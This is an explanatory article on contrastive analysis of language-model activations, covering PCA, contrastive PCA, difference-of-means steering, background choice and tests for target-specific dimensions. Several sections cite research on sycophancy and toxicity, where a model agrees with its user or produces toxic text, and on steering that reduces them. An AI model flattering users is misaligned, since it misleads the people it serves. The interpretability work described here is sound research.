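# Isolating what a neural network does on one data distribution by contrast with a background

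## What is compared, and why a background is needed

Contrastive analysis of a neural network compares the network's internal activity on two sets of inputs to find what is particular to one of them, called the target. The other set is the background. To study how a language model handles medical questions, a researcher might use ten thousand such questions as the target and ten thousand questions on other subjects as the background.

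The second set is needed because a network processing medical questions also has to process features that other questions share. A medical question is an English sentence with a length and a grammar, and in a chat system it sits inside formatting that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. The largest variation in the network's activity on medical questions therefore probably comes from these shared features, and would also appear on questions about cooking or tax law. Variation related to medicine is likely to be smaller.

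Zou, Hsu and colleagues described this problem in 2013 for topic models, statistical models that group words by how often they occur together. In *Contrastive Learning Using Spectral Methods*, they wrote that a topic model fitted to computer science papers finds English syntax and uninteresting correlations between stop words (words such as "the" and "of"), instead of the intended topics, such as theory, systems and graphics. Activity inside language models is mixed in a similar way. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) read a model's state just before it produced a desired behaviour. They described that state as a mixture of preparation for the behaviour, chat formatting, the user's question and generic information about how text continues.

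### The parts of a network and the tools for describing them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer performs arithmetic on the previous layer's output and adds the result to it. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called its activation. *VIAS* (2026) describes the activation as the running representation that the model uses to choose the next token. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which are the numbers the layers multiply by, stay fixed after training. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which some quantity, such as the model's error on a question, would change if that weight rose slightly.

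An activation h is a list of d numbers, so it can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. A direction v is an arrow of length one in that space. The projection of h onto v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, giving a single score for how far the point lies along the arrow. With h = (3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Directions get so much attention because many features of the input seem to behave like directions in activation space, at least approximately. This is still a hypothesis, and *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) describes it as one that interpretability research increasingly relies on.

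The variance of a set of inputs along v is the average squared distance of their scores from the mean score. The d × d covariance matrix C gives this variance for any v as vᵀCv. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how strongly two coordinates rise and fall together.

An eigenvector of C is a direction v that C scales without turning, so that Cv = λv, and λ is the variance along v. Principal component analysis (PCA) lists the eigenvectors from the largest λ to the smallest. If two coordinates each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the first principal component is the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), with variance 9, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), with variance 1. The first component accounts for 90% of the total variance, even though the two coordinates have equal variance.

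PCA is a natural first tool for activations, but it has the problem described above. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) applied it to models' activations on scientific abstracts. A few components, often fewer than 10% of the dimensions, accounted for nearly all the variance, while the vocabulary that separates condensed-matter physics from particle physics appeared along lower-ranked components. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined the top ten components in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. One end of these directions mixed words of agreement ("indeed", "truly") with code fragments that have no clear connection to sycophancy.

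Sometimes the wanted signal is the largest one, and PCA finds it. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), the first principal component captured most of the difference between the average activations on memory questions and on reasoning questions. But we can't tell from PCA on the target alone when this is the case.

A more flexible model, such as a variational autoencoder, can have the same problem. This type of network compresses data into a few hidden variables and rebuilds the data from them. *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* (2022) points out that such a model may miss the interesting factors entirely if the uninteresting ones explain most of the variance in the target.

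Activations can also be described with a sparse autoencoder, a separate model trained to disentangle overlapping concepts. This is useful because a single coordinate rarely stands for a single thing, and networks appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. In the form given in *CircuitSteer* (2026), an encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where h is the activation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. The list z is much longer than h, and most of its entries, called latents, are zero for any given input. If the inputs on which a latent is active have something recognisable in common, researchers treat the latent as a learned feature.

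These tools only describe the network. To find out whether a direction affects what the network does, one has to intervene on it. Ablation removes the direction by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the score along v to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. One can also ablate a latent or a weight by setting it to zero. Steering adds the direction by replacing h with h + sv while the network runs, where s is the strength. The later layers then process the altered activation, and the weights stay the same, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. The same direction can therefore be used to measure activations, by projection, and to control the network, by addition.

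### The general task and the four quantities

The task is to find what is enriched in a target T relative to a background B. *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* (2023) formulates this as a model of how the data arise. Every observation depends on a salient variable, which is of interest, and a background variable, which is not. Both vary in the target, but the salient variable is constant in the background set, so any variation there is uninteresting by construction.

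Suppose that the activations on T are the sum of a shared part and a specific part that vary independently, so their variances add. Along some direction, the target might have a variance of 45, of which 40 is shared and 5 is specific, while the background has a variance of 40. PCA on the target alone ranks this direction below a purely shared one with a variance of 50. Subtracting the background variance leaves 5 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so the first now ranks higher. The shared part cancels completely only if it varies equally in both sets. If the medical questions vary more in length than the background questions do, some of the variation in length remains after the subtraction and appears specific to the medical questions.

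Researchers compare four quantities between the target and the background. Comparing averages shows how a typical target input differs from a typical background input. Comparing variances shows the directions in which target inputs vary more than background inputs. Comparing feature frequencies shows which latents are active more often, or more strongly, on the target. Comparing weight importance shows which weights the network needs more for the target than for the background.

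de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, give the difference between averages and variances in terms of brain recordings. One can ask which neurons fire more in condition A than in condition B, or one can ask which groups of neurons fluctuate together more in A. An invented example with three directions shows how far apart the answers can be.

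| Direction | Mean in T | Mean in B | Variance in T | Variance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Medical vocabulary | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis versus dosage | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

PCA on the target finds the length and format direction, which accounts for 100 of the 110 units of variance. The difference of means points along medical vocabulary and has no component along the other two directions. The ratio of target variance to background variance is 1 for length and format, 1 for medical vocabulary, and 9 for diagnosis versus dosage, so comparing variances finds diagnosis versus dosage, the direction along which medical questions differ among themselves. The right contrast depends on the goal. Steering a model towards medical talk requires the vocabulary direction, while learning what distinctions the model draws within medicine requires the diagnosis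 versus dosage direction.

The comparison can be made on latents or on weights. For a latent, one can compute its enrichment, which is how often it is active on target inputs divided by how often it is active on background inputs. A latent that is active on 30% of target inputs and 2% of background inputs has an enrichment of 15, while one that is active on 95% of both has an enrichment of 1, however prominent it looks in the target. For a weight, one might compare how much removing it raises the error on each set.

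### Where the methods came from

Comparing variances between two conditions was standard in brain-signal analysis long before anyone applied it to language models. Common spatial patterns, a technique in use since about 1990, takes two stretches of electrical recording from the scalp, for example one at rest and one during a task. It finds the weighted combinations of electrodes whose variance is largest in one stretch relative to the other. It does not use averages, so it suits signals whose average is zero in both conditions.

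The design comes from case-control studies in medicine and genetics. A researcher with gene-expression measurements from cancer patients may want to find subtypes of the disease, but differences due to sex and ethnicity are likely to be larger than those between subtypes. Healthy people from a similar population have the same demographic variation without the subtypes, so their measurements make a suitable background. *Contrastive latent variable modeling with application to case-control sequencing experiments* (2021) describes the 2013 work by Zou and colleagues as one of the first steps towards methods for making this comparison.

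That work subtracted γ times the background's moments from the target's. In a collection of documents, the moments are the probabilities that two or three words chosen at random from the same document are a particular pair or triple. If a topic generates 30% of the target documents and 20% of the background documents, setting γ = 1.5 reduces its weight to 0.30 − 1.5 × 0.20 = 0. A topic found only in the target keeps its full weight, and one found only in the background gets a negative weight. Zou and colleagues proved that the method works as long as γ is at least the largest ratio of target weight to background weight among the shared topics.

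They tried it on a corpus of about 800,000 news articles, with articles about the USA as the target and articles about economics as the background. Stock markets and trade dominated the American topics without subtraction, but basketball, baseball and scientific research ranked highest with γ = 2. Fifty background documents were enough to bring out sports and space as American topics, so the background can be too small to support a good model of its own.

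Contrastive PCA applies the subtraction to covariance matrices. It looks for directions with high variance in the target and low variance in the background. Abid, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in a preprint, *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), and then published a journal version, *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (2018). Their best-known demonstration used 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones superimposed on photographs of grass. PCA mostly picked up variation in the grass, and the two digits overlapped in the plot. With other photographs of grass as the background, contrastive PCA separated the zeros and ones into two clusters. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (Hawke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve methods of this family from 2018 to 2025, and geneticists are still adding to it. *The Rayleigh Quotient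 and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) extends contrastive PCA to spatial data and to curves.

Work on language models began by comparing averages. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two basic methods: Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, and Contrastive Activation Addition does the same over many pairs. Later work compared variances. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used differences and ratios of variance to find directions in language models. To choose weight changes that would not damage older abilities, *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) compared the covariance of activations on pretraining text with their covariance on a new task.

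Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much unwanted structure in the data can harm steering. For ten concepts from a steering benchmark, they built two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. On the skewed data, a steering direction made from averages alone mostly captured the topic. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, where 1 means that two directions coincide, and its steering score was 0.306, down from 0.565 on the natural mix. After they filtered the direction through a contrast of variances, the similarity fell to 0.071 and the score on the skewed data rose to 0.543. They introduced the skew deliberately and made it quite heavy, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what to expect on ordinary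 datasets.

### Contrastive learning and classification

Contrastive analysis, which compares a target with a background, is easily confused with contrastive learning, which in most of machine learning is a way of training a network. Contrastive learning uses pairs that belong together, such as two altered copies of one photograph or an image and its caption. Training pulls the representations of each pair together and pushes those of unrelated items apart. This method has no equivalent of a target and a background, and *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* states in a footnote that the two are unrelated.

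The literature does not use the two terms consistently, though. Zou and colleagues called their subtraction of moments "contrastive learning", and *Contrastive multiple correspondence analysis (cMCA)* uses the same term for its own method, which looks for subgroups within political parties by comparing a target group with a background group. The two ideas can also be combined. *Separating common from salient patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) uses training objectives from contrastive learning to separate factors common to the target and background from factors found only in the target.

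Training a classifier to tell T from B is more similar, but still a different task. In the table above, a linear classifier would use only medical vocabulary. The means lie six standard deviations apart, so if the scores are bell-shaped and the threshold is 3, it would get only about one input in 700 wrong. We would learn nothing about diagnosis and dosage from this accuracy. Abid and colleagues make the same point about tests for a difference in means between two groups, which identify features that differ between the sets but don't look for patterns inside the target.

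One of their experiments shows the distinction on real data. The target was protein measurements from 270 mice that had received electric shocks, some of which had Down syndrome. The background was measurements from 135 mice that had received none. A classifier would have looked for whatever best separates shocked mice from unshocked ones. Contrastive PCA, without using any labels for the syndrome, split the shocked mice into two groups, mostly matching those with and without the syndrome. Ordinary PCA had shown no clear clusters.

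Hawke and colleagues take the split as a sign that the shocks affect the two kinds of mice through different mechanisms. This interpretation is less certain than the split itself, because by their own description the unshocked mice used as the background did not have Down syndrome. The background therefore lacked the protein differences that come with the syndrome regardless of shocks, so subtracting it could not remove them.

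## Choosing the target and the background

The background must contain the variation one wants to discount and lack the variation one wants to find. The unshocked mice fit this rule because they probably had the same natural variation as the shocked mice, such as differences in sex and age, but they lacked the effects of the shocks and the differences due to Down syndrome.

Each half of the rule prevents a different error. In the medical example, length and format had a variance of 100 in both sets. If every background question had the same length and format, the background variance along that direction would fall to about 0, so subtraction would leave the full 100 and format would look specific to medicine. If the background consisted of veterinary questions, it might vary as much between diagnosis and dosage as the target does, and subtraction would leave no variance along that direction.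 A researcher can notice the first error by inspecting the result, but not the second, because the feature is missing from it. This is a particular problem for safety features that occur in both sets.

The target set must also vary along the direction we want to find. If it contains only dosage questions, it has no variance between diagnosis and dosage, so no choice of background can reveal the direction that separates them.

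### Kinds of background

Abid and colleagues list five kinds of background, with examples from medicine and imaging. Work on language models adds general text and earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved before some stage of training. The examples below show what each kind might look like for a language model.

| Background | Example | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Law exam questions, against medical exam questions | Exam format and the grammar of questions |
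| Homogeneous group | Python programs, against programs in ten languages | Variation within a language, such as program length |
| Second mixed group | Questions from ten branches of law, against ten branches of medicine | The general effect of mixing subjects |
| Before-treatment data | Questions alone, against the same questions after an instruction to flatter | The content of the questions |
| Signal-free data | A prompt template with neutral filler, against the template with real content | The template and chat markers |
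| General text | Prose sentences from many sources, against sentences about food | Common words and sentence structure |
| Earlier checkpoint | The same prompts in the network before fine-tuning | Whatever the network already did with those prompts |

General text is easy to obtain, but subtracting it cancels less than subtracting a matched prompt. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared the two in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Tuomi read the activations with a logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it favours. When Tuomi subtracted the activation for "The cold dog was" from the one for "The hot dog was", food words appeared from layer 8 onwards. When the background was the average activation over 100 English prose sentences, they appeared only from about layer 24. Arbitrary web text, which includes code and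 lists, left a noisier remainder than prose.

Before-treatment data can cancel much more, because the two inputs share most of their words. Ye and colleagues used such a background in a method they call tail subtraction. To make a model talk about dogs, they gave it an instruction to mention dogs, some example answers, and a new question with an unfinished answer ending in "I feel less stressed with my". They took the activation at that point and subtracted the activation for a matched ending without the instruction or example answers. This removed much of what the question and the unfinished answer contributed. The result steered the model better than the target activations alone or an ordinary contrast.

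When the background is an earlier checkpoint, both networks get the same inputs, so length, topic and format match perfectly. The contrast then shows whatever training changed, including changes the researcher didn't intend to study. For example, comparing an aligned model with its base version may pick up the chat format along with the alignment. The two networks also need roughly the same coordinates, so that a direction means the same thing in both. Separately trained networks don't reliably share coordinates. When Tuomi read the same distinction in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the top ten tokens overlapped by 0.08 on average.

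A background doesn't have to copy the unwanted structure exactly. Abid and colleagues got similar results on their digits when they replaced the photographs of grass with ones of bikes or the sky. This is encouraging, but photographs of different subjects share much simple structure, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness, while two sets of text can differ much more in form.

### Matching format, length and position

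Matching means making the target and background alike in everything except the property under study. For large sets, one could pair each medical question with a non-medical question that has the same template and number of tokens. If a fifth of the medical questions are multiple-choice, a fifth of the background questions should be too. The mix of topics should also match when the property isn't a topic. Xenos and colleagues used skewed datasets and got a steering direction that mostly captured the topic.

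Tuomi gives more detailed rules for pairs of prompts. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, and the researcher should read the activations at the same position in both. Many language models encode position by rotating some of their internal vectors, so the same word can produce different activations at position 5 and position 50. Using the same position lets this effect cancel. Tail subtraction appears to break this rule, since the instruction and examples push the ending to a later position. It still improved steering, so the error from unequal length does not always make the method fail.

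First tokens can dominate a covariance matrix computed over all tokens. At layer 8 of Phi-2, the first token's activation had a length of 941, against about 45 for other tokens. Variance depends on squares, so one first-token activation contributes about as much squared length as 437 ordinary ones. The simplest remedy is to leave first tokens out.

A difference at the first token can also affect activations later in the prompt. Tuomi changed "The cold dog was" to "the cold dog was" and again compared it with "The hot dog was", reading both at the last token. At layer 20, the best-ranked food word fell from rank 3 to rank 12, counting from 0, and the cosine similarity with a cleaner version of the same contrast fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The capital letter alone produced a difference of length 40, compared with 68 for the contrast between the hot dog and the cold dog. By layer 24 the food words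 had recovered despite the mismatched capital, so the damage was limited to the middle layers. Tuomi recommends starting both prompts with a few shared words, such as "My grandmother said that", so that the first difference comes several tokens in.

The token at the reading position, called the current token, should match as well, because even a swap of near-synonyms can hide a much larger difference in meaning. Tuomi compared sentences about reading a novel and watching a lecture that ended with "extremely boring" or "extremely dull". When both sentences ended in "dull", words about literature and lectures appeared from early layers. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference at layer 1 had a length of about 30 instead of 3 to 5, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" dominated. The intended contrast appeared only around layers 30 to 32.

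The third rule concerns the model's next-token prediction. Tuomi compared "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan", reading at "Japan", where the model predicts "is" both times. The shared prediction cancelled, leaving words about places on one side and words about money on the other. One token later, at "is", the predictions differ, and the contrast gave names of capital cities and currencies. The second reading is useful for studying the model's answer, but it obscures information the model holds for later tokens.

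These demonstrations show what can go wrong, but not how often. Tuomi chose the most illustrative cases from several hundred readings, and most of the work was on one small model.

Steering also depends on which tokens the activations come from. Ye and colleagues kept the steering procedure fixed across three models and changed only the text and the tokens from which they took activations. They counted an output as a success if it showed the desired behaviour and remained readable.

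| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer showing the behaviour | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The answer alone did worst, although it visibly contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues took the best score over a range of layers and strengths, so the figures show what each source can achieve after tuning. They conclude that the useful signal comes mainly from just before the model acts. A contrast with a well-matched background can therefore still fail if both sets come from the wrong position, because subtraction can only isolate a property that is present in the target activations.

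### Using several backgrounds

Even carefully chosen pairs of prompts usually differ in more than one way. "Hot dog" and "cold dog", for example, differ in temperature as well as edibility. Tuomi's remedy is to contrast the target with several backgrounds, such as "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog", and average the differences. These backgrounds all differ from the target in the intended way, but their incidental features vary.

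Suppose each difference is s + aᵢ, where s is the intended part and aᵢ is an incidental part. If the N incidental parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other, averaging the differences leaves s unchanged and shrinks the incidental part to 1/√N of its original length, or about 45% with five backgrounds. In Pythia-1.4B, another small language model, averaging over five backgrounds moved the highest-ranked food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it moved from rank 60 to rank 20, still outside the top ten.

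Averaging over backgrounds can't remove an incidental difference between the target and all of them. Cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs are all animals, so each contrast with "hot dog" includes the absence of an animal as well as the presence of food. Tuomi measured both parts in the contrast with "cold dog", where edibility scored +21 and "petness" −20 at layer 20. Separating them would require some backgrounds that are neither food nor animals.

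Pooling the inputs of several backgrounds into one set can cause problems when comparing variances. This problem partly motivated *unique component analysis*, the method of *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021). In a study of frightened faces, the available backgrounds were faces showing six other emotions, and the variation in the pooled set might not have represented the variation in any single background.

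If two backgrounds of equal size each have a variance of 1 along some direction, but their means are +3 and −3, the pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10. Subtracting it would penalise the direction heavily, although neither background varies much along it. Conversely, if six backgrounds have equal sizes and means, and a direction has a variance of 12 in one and 0 in the other five, the average variance is only 2. If the target also has a variance of 12 along that direction, subtraction leaves 10, even though one background could have explained all of it.

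### A test with five comparison sets

*CircuitSteer* includes a direct test of how much the background matters. The method finds a circuit of sparse autoencoder latents at several layers of a model. An edge joins two latents in neighbouring autoencoder layers if they are active on the same input and their decoder directions are sufficiently similar. Each edge gets a specificity score:

S = P(edge | target) − P(edge | background)

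Here P is the fraction of inputs on which the edge appears. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges above a threshold of 0.05. It then averages the decoder directions of their latents at each layer to get steering vectors.

The researchers applied this to two behaviours of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The toxicity target was a set of web prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The sycophancy target was a set of multiple-choice questions in which a person states a view before asking the model for its own. For the background, they tried the original comparison set, a new draw from the same domain, two collections of unrelated text (WikiText-103 and OpenWebText), and random resplits of the original data. Only the resplits also changed the target examples.

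In the table below, edge overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Cosine is the cosine similarity between the steering vectors and the original ones. Reduction is how much steering lowered the toxicity score or the probability of the sycophantic answer.

| Comparison set | Toxicity: overlap | Cosine | Reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Cosine | Reduction |
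|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Same domain, new draw | 0.818 | 0.944 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.364 | 0.646 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.071 | 0.601 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.000 |
| Random resplits | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.767 | 0.073 |

Unrelated text still worked as a background for toxicity. An overlap of 0.071 means that two circuits of 30 edges share only four, yet the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.601 and still reduced toxicity. Different latents can have similar decoder directions, and averaging over many of them hides much of the difference. Toxicity is also largely a property of the words in the prompt, so almost any ordinary text lacks it. The smaller reduction with OpenWebText could be due to chance, because the effect varied by about 0.2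 from prompt to prompt and the main experiments used only 50 target prompts.

For sycophancy, the unrelated text failed completely as a background. *CircuitSteer* attributes this to the text's lack of the multiple-choice format. In an invented example, a format edge appears on every target question and a sycophancy edge appears on 40% of them. Against a background of multiple-choice questions, where the format edge always appears and the sycophancy edge appears 10% of the time, the scores are 1 − 1 = 0 for format and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for sycophancy. Against WikiText, the scores could be 1 for format and 0.4 for sycophancy. If 30 format edges score 1, they fill the circuit and leave out the sycophancy edge.

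Format doesn't explain why the new draw from the same domain also did badly. It reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, while the random resplits reduced it by 0.073 with a similar edge overlap. The steering vectors differed more, with cosines of 0.446 and 0.767, but it is unclear why. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with several background draws, even when the format matches, and to compare the resulting directions as well as the selected latents.

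### Testing a candidate background

Two statistical tests can check a background before any subtraction. Park, Sun and colleagues, in *Systematic Background Selection for Enhanced Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, proposed BasCoD, which tests whether a candidate background contains variation that the target lacks. Hawke and colleagues give its linear form in their review. For the target (j = 0) and each candidate background j, the model is:

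xⱼ = Γ_c cⱼ + Γ_s,ⱼ sⱼ + εⱼ

The hidden variables cⱼ are common to all the datasets, sⱼ are specific to dataset j, and εⱼ is Gaussian noise. The columns of each matrix Γ are the directions along which these variables change the data. A valid background has sⱼ = 0, so its directions all lie in the space that the target's directions span. Writing Γⱼ for all the directions of dataset j, and P₀ for projection onto the target's space, the null hypothesis is:

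Γⱼ = P₀Γⱼ

BasCoD computes the correlation between each column of Γⱼ and its projection onto the target's space, applies Fisher's transformation to stabilise the correlations, and combines the results into a chi-squared statistic. A small p-value is evidence against the background. If the target spans the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional space, for example, projection leaves the background direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) unchanged but reduces (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.6, 0, 0), because most of that direction lies outside the target's space.

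Such extra variation can weaken the contrast. Suppose the target has a variance of 5 along the direction we want, and the background has a variance of 10 along its own direction, whose cosine with the first is 0.6. The background then has a variance of 0.6² × 10 = 3.6 along the direction we want, so subtracting it leaves only 1.4.

A background can pass BasCoD and still be unsuitable. An exact copy of the target would pass, but subtracting it would remove everything. With enough data, the test would probably also reject most text backgrounds for language models, including some that work in practice, because natural text on one topic varies in ways that text on another doesn't. Cooking questions, for example, vary in ways that medical questions don't. Comparing the size of the mismatch across candidates may therefore be more useful than a pass or fail result. Park and colleagues tried the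 method on single-cell gene data. *Processed single-cell RNA-seq data with inflammation treatment* (2026), a data record for the study, lists it under a later title that specifies single-cell genomics.

### Counting the target-specific dimensions

The second test, which Hawke and colleagues developed in 2024, checks whether the target has any directions that the background lacks. Let V_T be the space spanned by the top d_T principal components of the target, and V_B the space spanned by the top d_B components of the background. The contrastive dimension is the dimension of what remains of V_T after removing its projection onto V_B.

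Principal angles measure how far apart two such spaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in V_T and any direction in V_B. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of U_T and U_B are the principal components, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of a matrix:

cos θₖ = λₖ = σₖ(U_Tᵀ U_B)

Take a target plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a background plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The planes share a line, so the first cosine is 1 and the angle is 0°. The second cosine is 0.6, which gives an angle of about 53°. The target has one dimension of its own. In general, the estimate is:

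d̂ = (number of k with λₖ < 1 − ε) + max(d_T − d_B, 0)

The researcher has to choose the tolerance ε, which allows for sampling error. At ε = 0.01, angles above about 8° count, while at ε = 0.1 only those above about 26° do.

Hawke and colleagues use a contrastive bootstrap to test whether the dimension is greater than zero. They sample with replacement, drawing a new target from the original target and a new background from the target and background combined. This imitates a background that contains everything in the target. They compute the smallest λ and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of resampled values below the observed one. If 12 of the 1,000 are lower, p = 0.012, which suggests that the target has directions of its own. If no such directions appear, their review recommends running an ordinary analysis of the target or trying a different background.

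The test assumes that the data lie in linear spaces with fewer than half as many dimensions as the activations, plus noise of equal variance in every direction. It also assumes Gaussian hidden variables, and the estimate is reliable only if there are clear gaps between the eigenvalues. Linearity may hold approximately for activations, but Hawke and colleagues warn that curved structure can hide differences. Equal noise is less plausible, since some directions in a network vary far more than others. The choice of d_T is also risky, because a small d_T would exclude the physics vocabulary described earlier, which appeared along lower-ranked components. Tokens from one text aren't independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole texts.

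Even if all the assumptions hold, a result of zero does not rule out differences between the target and the background. The test compares spaces, not amounts of variance, so a direction with a variance of 9 in the target and 1 in the background can count as fully shared. It also centres each dataset separately, which removes any difference in means. In the medical example, it could therefore miss both the distinction between diagnosis and dosage and the use of medical vocabulary.

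## Subtracting averages

The simplest contrast subtracts the average background activation from the average target activation. The result, μ_T − μ_B, is the difference of means. It is easy to estimate because when activations have 4,000 entries, so does the mean, while a covariance matrix has 16 million.

### What the subtraction cancels

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write the activation on target input i as a sum:

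xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction representing what the target inputs have in common, and αᵢ is how strongly input i shows it. The constant b is present in every activation of the model, and vᵢ is the remainder specific to input i. If the remainders are independent and point in no consistent direction, averaging over 100 inputs shrinks them to about a tenth of their typical size, just as averaging over several backgrounds shrinks the incidental differences between them.

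The common part f usually mixes the property of interest with other things that the target inputs share. It helps to split it into a specific part s and a shared part c, and to ignore the small remainder:

μ_T = s + c + b

μ_B = c + b

μ_T − μ_B = s

This works only if the background contains as much of c as the target does. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) describes sports stories as the sum of a sports part, a part common to all stories, and the constant. Suppose these parts have lengths 3, 10 and 100 and are at right angles to each other.

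| Average subtracted | What remains | Cosine with sports |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sports, stories and constant | 0.03 |
| General text | Sports and stories | 0.29 |
| Stories without sports | Sports | 1.00 |

Subtracting the average over general text, called mean-centring, removes the constant, which is large in real models. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, over stories of one genre at a time, then ranked the vocabulary by how well each token matched the average. At layer 29, the same five words topped the lists for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

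Centring also improved steering. In one experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that demonstrate a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to GPT-J-6B's activations while it processed a new question with no examples. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the constant did not seem to predict which layers benefited.

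### Counterbalancing

Mean-centring leaves the shared part c in place. Subtracting the average of a counterbalancing set, which shares every property of the target except one, can remove it. ojorgensen tried this on the sports stories. With mean-centring alone, the top words included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which would suit many dramatic stories. With stories from different genres as the background, the list became "applause", "clinch", "cheering", "spectators" and "scoreboard". These lists are anecdotal evidence, and ojorgensen had not yet run a systematic experiment.

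Subtracting the average of a mixed background also subtracts the other genres. Suppose the background contains equal numbers of sports, fantasy and science fiction stories, and each genre has its own direction with a strength of 3. The background average then has 1 along each direction, and the difference is +2 for sports, −1 for fantasy and −1 for science fiction. The cosine between this difference and the sports direction is only 0.82. With ten genres, the unwanted parts are smaller and the cosine rises to 0.95.

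The background can also be deliberately chosen as an opposite. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" cancels the constant they share, but the result means "more love and less hate", which is a different direction from love alone if the two are not exact opposites in activation space. Jorgensen and colleagues compared this method with mean-centring by steering GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments. A mean-centred average over loving text reduced toxicity more than "Love" minus "Hate" did, and more than the same average without centring. Mean-centring also applies more widely, because many properties, such as being a fantasy story, have no obvious opposite.

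### A topic confound in numbers

An average also picks up any difference in the make-up of the two sets. Suppose that one coordinate of the activations tracks flattery and another tracks politics. The flattery coordinate is 1.0 higher on average in the target. The politics coordinate is 5 for political inputs and 0 for all others, and 90% of the target but only 20% of the background is political. The difference of means is:

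μ_T − μ_B = (1.0, 0.9 × 5 − 0.2 × 5) = (1.0, 3.5)

This vector has length 3.64, so its cosine with the politics direction is 3.5 / 3.64 = 0.96, and its cosine with flattery is 0.27. Steering with it would mostly add politics. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the error doesn't come from chance. The skewed datasets of Xenos and colleagues produced a direction like this in a real model.

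The problem disappears if political inputs make up the same share of both sets, whatever that share is. At 50% in both, the politics averages are both 2.5 and cancel. Small imbalances do limited damage. Shares of 60% and 50% leave a politics difference of 0.5, and the cosine with flattery is 0.89. If the sets can't be rebalanced, one can subtract the average for political background inputs from the average for political target inputs, do the same for the non-political inputs, and average the two results. Each subtraction gives (1.0, 0).

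Both remedies require the researcher to know about the confound. Mean-centring is especially prone to such confounds, because general text seldom shares the target's topic. If 2% of the general text were political and the flattery difference were still 1.0, the politics difference would be 4.4 and the cosine with flattery would fall to 0.22.

### Reading a difference as words

One way to notice such a confound is to translate the difference into words with the logit lens. The lens applies the output matrix W_U to an earlier layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The word lists for the story genres came from this method.

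At intermediate layers, the reading of a single activation is often uninformative. In Phi-2, Tuomi got words such as "not", "made" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting one set of scores from the other removes what they share, and because multiplication by a matrix is linear, this is the same as reading the difference between the activations:

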